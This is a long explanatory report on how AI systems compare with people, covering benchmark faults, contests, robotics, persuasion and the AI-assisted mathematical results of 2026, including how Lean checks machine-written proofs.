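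Models still do worse when a test penalises false answers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* reported a best score of 54 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall and hallucination scored from −100 to +100. That is far from error-free recall, though the article gives no human score for comparison.

### How faulty questions distort scores

Scores also depend on whether the test is correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If 42% of a test's answers are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores 58%, and a test-taker who scores much higher has probably seen the answers. The corrections probably explain some of the rise in Tier 4 scores, but not most of it. Even if Opus 4.5 lost the marks for every faulty problem and Tier 4 had the average share of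 them, its score of under 10% would mean that it solved fewer than about 17% of the sound problems, far below Fable 5's 88%.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, has faults that can raise or lower scores. In February 2026, OpenAI reported auditing 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, the automatic tests rejected some correct solutions, so a programmer who solved every task correctly could still fail about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. These errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass a faulty test that a programmer new to the problem could fail with a correct solution.

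Even when a test's questions are sound, a comparison can be misleading if the competitors are scored on different tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Those nine tasks make up 7% of the test, so including them could change Fable's score by several points.

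The number of attempts also affects the comparison. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem each time, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts but only a 3% chance of solving it all five times. Testers could honestly report either figure. The right figure to compare with a person who had one attempt is 50%.

### Contests

Competitions avoid some of these difficulties because the problems are new and the human contestants are among the best in their field. At the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Five students had perfect scores. The Olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own.

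In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. Two months earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had beaten an OpenAI system in a ten-hour programming contest to find good solutions to a problem with no known best answer. These results are more than a year old, and the newest systems are much stronger, so the results are useful mainly as a minimum estimate of what AI can do now.

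Contests give machines and people equal time but not equal resources. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and submit the best answer. That is acceptable in a test of what machines can do at any price, but it makes the result a poor guide to cost. Contest problems also have known solutions that a talented person can find in a few hours, while research problems often have no known solution and can't be solved that quickly.

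### Using a computer

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI system can operate a computer as an office worker does. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task on a part of the test that does not need the internet, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Human testers completed about 72% of tasks on the original OSWorld, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had already exceeded that rate. The human result on the original test does not show whether Astra's 72.6% is human level, because OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks and needs its own human baseline.

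Scores on such tests also understate the effect of failures, because they do not include the time people spend dealing with them. If a system completes 73% of its tasks, somebody has to find and repair the other 27%, and checking may take nearly as long as doing the work.

### Physical tasks and Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people do not notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently, so people find it hard, but it may not need much computation.

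Moravec's paradox describes the machines of his time and is not a law about what machines can do. General models have recently become much better at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic has also shown the model controlling real robots that solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. In its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic said that on RoboDojo, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, so at least one of those systems presumably still did better.

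None of these RoboDojo results includes a human score. An adult can unscrew a bottle cap almost every time, so a success rate of 65% on simple manipulation would be poor for a person. However, a person steering the simulated arms from the same camera images might also struggle. The simulation leaves out much of what makes housework difficult, such as wet dishes, tangled laundry and a child who walks into the room, so a robot that does well on RoboDojo could still be unable to do useful work in a kitchen.

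Among physical tasks, driving has the best evidence comparing AI with humans. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared crash rates over its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Serious crashes are rare, so the figure is uncertain, and the company's own researchers did the study. The results are good evidence that a machine can drive more safely than the average person in the places where Waymo chose to operate, but they provide little evidence about other conditions, such as mountain roads in snowstorms.

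### Persuasion

AI systems have done well at persuasion, which is one part of social skill. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. These are unusually strong human opponents, since they persuade others for a living or compete at it. Donations are also better evidence of persuasion than opinions in a questionnaire, because they cost people money. But success at persuading a stranger once is weak evidence that AI could keep a colleague's trust for ten years.

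### From test scores to "every task"

Suppose that a system outperforms people on every task in a test. If the testers drew the tasks at random from some larger collection, a short calculation shows how often the system might still fail on the rest. Let p be its failure rate across the whole collection. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

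(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all of n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 successes and no failures, the limit is about 1%. For a system that beats the human baseline on all 55 games in the ARC-AGI-3 set for commercial models, the limit is about 5%.

These limits are far too loose to support a claim about every task. To show that a system has the 99.995% reliability it would need to win at 1,000 independent tasks, testers would need about 60,000 successes without a failure. No benchmark that compares machines with people is close to that size.

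Even a larger test would not be enough to show that an AI system outperforms humans at every task, because benchmark tasks are not a random sample of human work. Suppose that 40% of work consists of short computer tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that a test draws only on these. If a system succeeds at all 300 tasks in the test, its failure rate on that 40% is probably below 1%, but it could still fail at all of the other 60%.

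Test designers favour short tasks with clear answers because they are easy to score. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so benchmarks tend to include the tasks on which AI improves fastest. Even tests of professional work are selective. OpenAI's GDPval v2, for example, draws on projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. It is much harder to test whether a system could run a school for five years or notice that a patient is hiding something.

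Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a well-known test. ARC Prize believes this happened, intentionally or not, with the earlier versions of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Those tests use numbers to represent colours. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them, which suggests that its training data included a lot of similar material. ARC Prize made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones to make this kind of training harder.

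Some tests select their questions in ways that put machines at a disadvantage. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that AI models had failed, and ARC Prize revised or dropped games that people found too difficult. Machines might have moved ahead much sooner on a test made up of games that people cannot solve. A low score can therefore be as misleading as a high one about the share of human work that a machine can do.

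A better test would draw tasks at random from records of what people do at work, have skilled people and machines complete them under the same conditions, and not tell the graders whether a person or a machine did each one. It would still leave out work that nobody records, and the testers would have to decide how finely to divide a job into tasks. A nurse's shift could count as one task or as several hundred, and the machine's failure rate would depend on the choice.

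## Open mathematical problems that AI systems have solved

An open problem has no known solution, so it is a better test than a contest problem of whether a machine can do something new, as long as the problem really is open. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrongly wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted the post, according to The Decoder. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that were definitely open, although mathematicians have checked some of the results much more thoroughly than others.

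### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A finer grid can give more. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point in the middle of a large grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 1 instead of 4, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/65, it has 36.

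But a finer grid needs more points before most of them have all these partners. Erdős's best grids had about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, so the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof, according to Smithsonian magazine.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models, a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether it could contribute to research. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

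The proof develops the idea behind the grid. Suppose there is a collection of steps, each of length 1, and a set of points from which most of these steps lead to another point in the set. Each point then has roughly as many partners as there are steps. The model replaced the grid with points from richer number systems, which form lattices in higher and higher dimensions, and then flattened these lattices onto the plane. The numbers of steps and points both grow exponentially with the dimension, f. If there were 2^f steps and 1,000^f points, for example, the number of steps would always be about the number of points to the power 0.1, so the advantage over n would never fade.

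Number theorists already knew how to build such number systems, but the connection with points in a plane surprised them. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter proof that they had checked themselves. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the explanation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One of the nine mathematicians, Will Sawin, saw that a single prime number could replace the many primes in the model's proof. According to OpenAI, Sawin also showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with that value, the formula guarantees only about 1.2 million pairs for a million points, fewer than a square grid has, so the result matters only for enormous sets.

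Alon and colleagues think most experts probably believed the conjecture, which may have discouraged people from looking for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites further work on the construction that Sawin and Terence Tao had published by July.

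### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point to a new one using formulas that only add, subtract and multiply the point's coordinates and fixed numbers. Its Jacobian determinant is a number calculated at each point. Wherever that number is not zero, the map is locally invertible, so two different points very close together cannot land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its modern form, is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are. The well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both claimed proofs, but others found subtle errors in them, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

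On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media. As Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, explain, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

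(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, x and y are zero, so only the z in the first formula is left. For the second point, xy = −3/2, and the three formulas give

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

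Checking the determinant takes longer, but Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls it "a tedious but simple calculus exercise". Ramos and colleagues used Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to confirm the counterexample on the day of the announcement. Nobody has to trust Claude Fable, because anyone can check the formulas. The map also disproves the conjecture in every dimension above three, since one can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

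Finding the map was much harder than checking it, as Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For a map of this degree to have a constant determinant, 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero. The map's three formulas together have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be hopeless.

Tao also explains that the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can come from three such pairs, since any of the roots can belong to the linear factor. This is why the map sends three points to the same place (the third is (−1, 3/2, 13/2)). But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor, and the map is locally invertible. Tao could not fully explain geometrically why, with the right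 restrictions, the pairs of polynomials form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, and ∇·u = 0.

u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force per unit of mass. The first equation is Newton's second law. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, internal friction and the outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

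The question is whether a smooth flow can blow up in finite time, meaning that the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit as a definite moment approaches. A much simpler equation behaves this way. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, the term (u·∇)u similarly makes the velocity affect its own rate of change, while viscosity tends to smooth the flow. In 1934, Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth.

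In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. Its official statement has four versions, and proving any one of them settles the prize problem:

- **A and B:** with no outside force, a fluid that starts smoothly stays smooth forever. A concerns unlimited space, and B concerns a flow that repeats periodically in space.
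- **C and D:** there is a smooth start and a smooth outside force for which no solution stays smooth forever. C concerns unlimited space, and D concerns the periodic case.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Statements A and B remain open, so it is still unknown whether a viscous fluid can blow up without an outside force.

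In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. Its centre shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite. For example, if the speed doubled while the volume fell to an eighth, the energy would halve, because energy is proportional to volume times speed squared.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. The equation gives the force needed to produce any given flow, but if the flow blows up, the force usually does too, which would mean pushing the fluid infinitely hard. In OpenAI's flow, acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

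### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It was training a new internal model, so it used agents running on that model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the version with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler solution in their prompts. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

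The successful group ran roughly 10,000 agents at once. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million, or $15 million to $20 million including the other problems. NPR based this on the price of OpenAI's best public model, which may differ from what the internal model costs to run. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

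The agents produced the mathematics, but people at OpenAI chose the problems, noticed that Navier–Stokes looked promising, and decided when to move agents and share ideas.

### Why use thousands of agents

Running many agents helps even if they never communicate, because only one of them has to succeed. Sharing partial results can help much more. Suppose a proof needs three difficult steps, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of finding each step. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three. If 10,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one finds the whole proof is about 1%. But about 100 agents will find each step, so if they share results, the group is almost certain to have all three.

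This works only if the agents can tell correct steps from wrong ones. Otherwise, a plausible mistake can spread through the whole group. Agents that share everything may also settle on the same approach, and if that approach fails, 10,000 of them may do no better than one. OpenAI's method reduces this risk by letting separate groups explore different approaches before combining their ideas.

OpenAI has not compared its 10,000 agents with a smaller group on the same problem. It also switched to a better version of the model during the effort, so nobody can tell how much the number of agents contributed. Large groups are not always necessary, since a model produced the unit distance proof in one shot.

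### The state of the Navier–Stokes proof

Few mathematicians think the result is wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. But he said the 166-page paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, and James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge also found that the Lean code does not match the proof in the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

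Mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but by late September they had learned little from the proof. By contrast, Alon and colleagues had a clear version of the proof for the unit distance problem within days.

### The dispute over credit

Alpöge had also been working on fluids, in a personal collaboration with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. With a lot of help from AI systems, including OpenAI's, they proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Their approach, called forcing, came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that Alpöge and Buckmaster published this result and two related ones just before OpenAI's announcement, along with Lean code that anyone could check. OpenAI released its own proof the same day.

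Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and then adopted their method. He told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about their work than it admitted. He also says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a rival company.

OpenAI agrees that it began work after hearing a rumour that it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. But it says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It admits that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI says it contacted them after finishing its proof and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It accepts that they were first to solve the forced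 Euler problem.

The mathematics does not settle the dispute. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, which fits Buckmaster's account. However, OpenAI's Euler proof covers the unforced case and, according to the company, uses a totally different method. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also developed forcing over several years, so agents could have learned about it from published papers.

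Even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, the rumour helped. Someone who hears that a famous problem has just been solved learns that it is within reach, which helps them decide where to spend millions of dollars. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can finish very hard mathematics, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen the right problem and the right time to attempt it by themselves.

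### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, and the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less than Navier–Stokes took.

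It is unclear who chose all the problems. Some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model may have posed some itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

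At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, all within about a day of publication, because a sign error in one also invalidated a construction in the other two. It had also revised 14 others. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) is a poor estimate of how many manuscripts are wrong, because people will need a long time to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

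The results also differ in importance. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* appeared in October.

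Mathematicians have already simplified the proof of at least one major result from the release, that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These zeros are hypothetical solutions of certain equations in number theory, and they would greatly disturb the expected pattern of the prime numbers. OpenAI's manuscript contained a proof of the result, which also follows from a stronger result in the same release related to the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted simpler and simpler proofs within weeks. Ben Green of Oxford obtained one through conversations with Astra, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the argument to three pages. The short proof is good evidence that the result is correct, because a specialist can check it line by line.

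### The Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI announced results on three more famous problems and published two of the results immediately. The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about turning an infinitely thin needle around in as small an area as possible. A set can contain a needle pointing in every direction and still have no area. The conjecture is that such a set must still be as large as the surrounding space when measured by its dimension. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number of dimensions.

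The other published result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best earlier methods take roughly 1.3ⁿ. The hypothesis is that no method can lower the base (the 2 or 1.3) past some fixed limit greater than 1.

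If OpenAI is right, the base can be made arbitrarily close to 1. For 1,000 variables, 1.3ⁿ has 114 digits, while 1.01ⁿ is only about 21,000. But a method with a smaller base may do so much extra work that it is slower on every puzzle of practical size, so the disproof alone would not make any computer program faster. The proof that generalised chess takes exponential time would also still hold.

OpenAI released the model's output on both problems, so outsiders can examine it. When Hindustan Times reported on the announcements, experts had only begun to work out what the results meant. The two results are much less certain than the Jacobian counterexample, which anyone could check in an afternoon.

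### The Yang–Mills proof

The third announcement of 26 October concerned another Millennium Prize problem, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The first part of the problem is to prove that the theory exists by constructing it rigorously, without simplifying approximations. The second is to prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have solved only the first part.

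OpenAI at first kept the 1,147-page proof secret and gave it to a committee of five outside physicists. On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members had checked that the roughly million-line Lean code corresponded to the problem, and they published the code. They said they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released that proof in late November, after more criticism of the secrecy.

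Experts still disagree about the result's significance. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called it a "very important milestone". He noted that the proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s, and guessed that the mass gap was still "pretty far off". Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, rejects the claim that the result solves half of the prize problem and sees few of the new ideas he thinks such a construction will need. He objects even more strongly to OpenAI's claims about related theories, including a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics, pointing out that the construction lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model.

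This disagreement is mainly about whether the theorem deserves OpenAI's description, rather than whether the proof's steps are valid. A proof assistant cannot settle the first question, and five people who do not fully understand the proof are a small group to rely on. For now, the Yang–Mills result has better support than an unchecked manuscript but much less than the unit distance proof.

### What selected successes can show

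Turing listed doing "something really new" among the things people said machines would never do. One confirmed success is enough to show that a machine can do it, and the unit distance proof and the Jacobian counterexample are both good examples. Experts had tried for decades to solve both problems without success, and people can follow the solutions. The unit distance proof uses known tools, but so do most proofs by people.

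These successes do not show how often AI systems succeed, because a published list of ten solutions looks the same whether the company tried ten problems or 10,000. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without finding a solution.

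The October release is more informative because OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted. But dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems (about 9%) does not give a reliable success rate, because a family is not the same as a solved problem and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

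The difficulty of the problems also matters. Some problems stay open because many talented people have failed to solve them, and others because hardly anyone has tried. The Navier–Stokes problem is clearly in the first group, but a very specialised question, perhaps one generated by a model, could easily be in the second. Solving a hundred neglected questions may be useful, but it is weak evidence of superhuman ability.

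Lists of open problems that AI systems have solved also favour machines in any comparison with people. Every problem on such a list is one that people had failed to solve, and the list never includes theorems that people have proved but an AI system could not.

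## How a machine-checked proof is verified, and the Riemann hypothesis

Some of the AI proofs of 2026 are so long that mathematicians trust them mainly because of their Lean code. How much trust the code deserves depends on what Lean checks and what people still have to check.

Reading is a poor way to check a very long proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. After four years, twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

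Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, has made this kind of checking common. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because mathematicians cannot personally verify every result they rely on.

### How Lean works

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. A term is an expression, such as 2 + 3, which has the type "whole number". Many programming languages can automatically check that an expression has the type the programmer declared. Lean checks a proof in the same way, by checking that the term has the type that represents the statement.

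The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a very short example. Here it is on three lines, with the names changed:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) :
    A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨ha, hb⟩ => ⟨hb, ha⟩
```

The top line names the theorem and lets A and B stand for any two statements. The middle line is the claim that if A and B are true, then B and A are true. It is also the type of all functions that turn a proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". The bottom line is a function of this type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with ha as the proof of A and hb as the proof of B, and the function swaps them.

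A small program, the kernel, checks this by working out the type of the bottom line. Since hb has type B and ha has type A, the pair ⟨hb, ha⟩ has type "B and A". The function therefore has the type on the middle line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the function returned ⟨ha, hb⟩ instead, the pair would have type "A and B", and Lean would reject the proof.

Most of Lean is outside the kernel. A much larger program, the elaborator, translates the abbreviations people write into complete terms. People can also replace the last line with "by grind", an instruction that makes Lean search for a proof. The search program may have bugs, but it still has to produce a term for the kernel to check. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted terms. The design suits language models well because an unreliable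 model can write the proof without making the check less reliable.

Long proofs also need earlier results. Mathlib, a library that mathematicians build together, contains definitions and proved theorems that any author can reuse. Lean has checked the proofs in Mathlib, but only people can judge whether the library's definitions match what mathematicians mean.

### The four conditions

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as checked in Lean. The people who develop Lean and Mathlib now use them as criteria. A proof can fail each of them:

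1. The formal statement has to be the right one. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, uses the example that the square of an odd number is odd, where n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. If an author left out the "+ 1", Lean would still accept a suitable proof, but the theorem would be about even numbers.
2. The code has to compile, which means that Lean processes all of it without errors. Logan (2025), in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, announced a proof that "compiles fully", but the files were not valid code for the current version of Lean, and the build did nothing. A build that checks nothing produces no errors.
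3. The code has to prove that exact statement. A theorem with the name "RH" might include an extra assumption that contains all the difficulty. Washburn (2025), in *Request build/review*, posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no declared gaps, and reviewers had to ask what it actually proved.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, and anything follows from a false one. Authors can also use the word "sorry" to leave a gap, which Lean allows with a warning. Finally, a proof might exploit a bug in the kernel.

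### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

Here s is a complex number, so it has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum is finite only when the real part is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every other value of s except 1. Leonhard Euler showed that the sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime:

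ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^−s) × 1/(1 − 3^−s) × 1/(1 − 5^−s) × ...

This is why the zeta function contains information about primes. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

If he was right, the primes stay close to their expected pattern however far one counts. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to x is always less than

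√x × ln x / 8π

once x is at least 2,657. For a trillion, this gives 1,000,000 × 27.6 / 25.1, or about 1.1 million, which is 0.003% of the number of primes. The actual error is much smaller, but the limit also holds for numbers that no computer could ever count up to.

### Alpöge's account of the work with Claude

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof only as Lean code.

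The approach starts from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, who dealt with a similar statement about finite number systems. That statement comes down to a limit on how many solutions certain equations have, and Stepanov obtained the limit from polynomials. A non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots as many times as they occur. If N solutions are all roots of the polynomial, and each occurs m times, then

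N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

For example, if the degree is 1,000 and every solution is a root 50 times over, there are at most 20 solutions. The hard part is finding a polynomial of low degree with such heavily repeated roots. Stepanov confirmed that roots were repeated by taking derivatives, which do not work for ordinary whole numbers.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge used a chain of theta lifts in place of derivatives. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetrical function, into another with different symmetries. Each lift in the chain corresponds to one repetition of a root.

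Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a setting he understood, and he credits Claude with working out how long the chain of lifts should be. The proof has to limit the size of a sum over primes up to X. Claude set the chain's length at about √X, so a sum up to one million would need about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", according to Freedom Bunker.

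A timeline that Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he also acknowledged he had not mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He took his description of Claude's part from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

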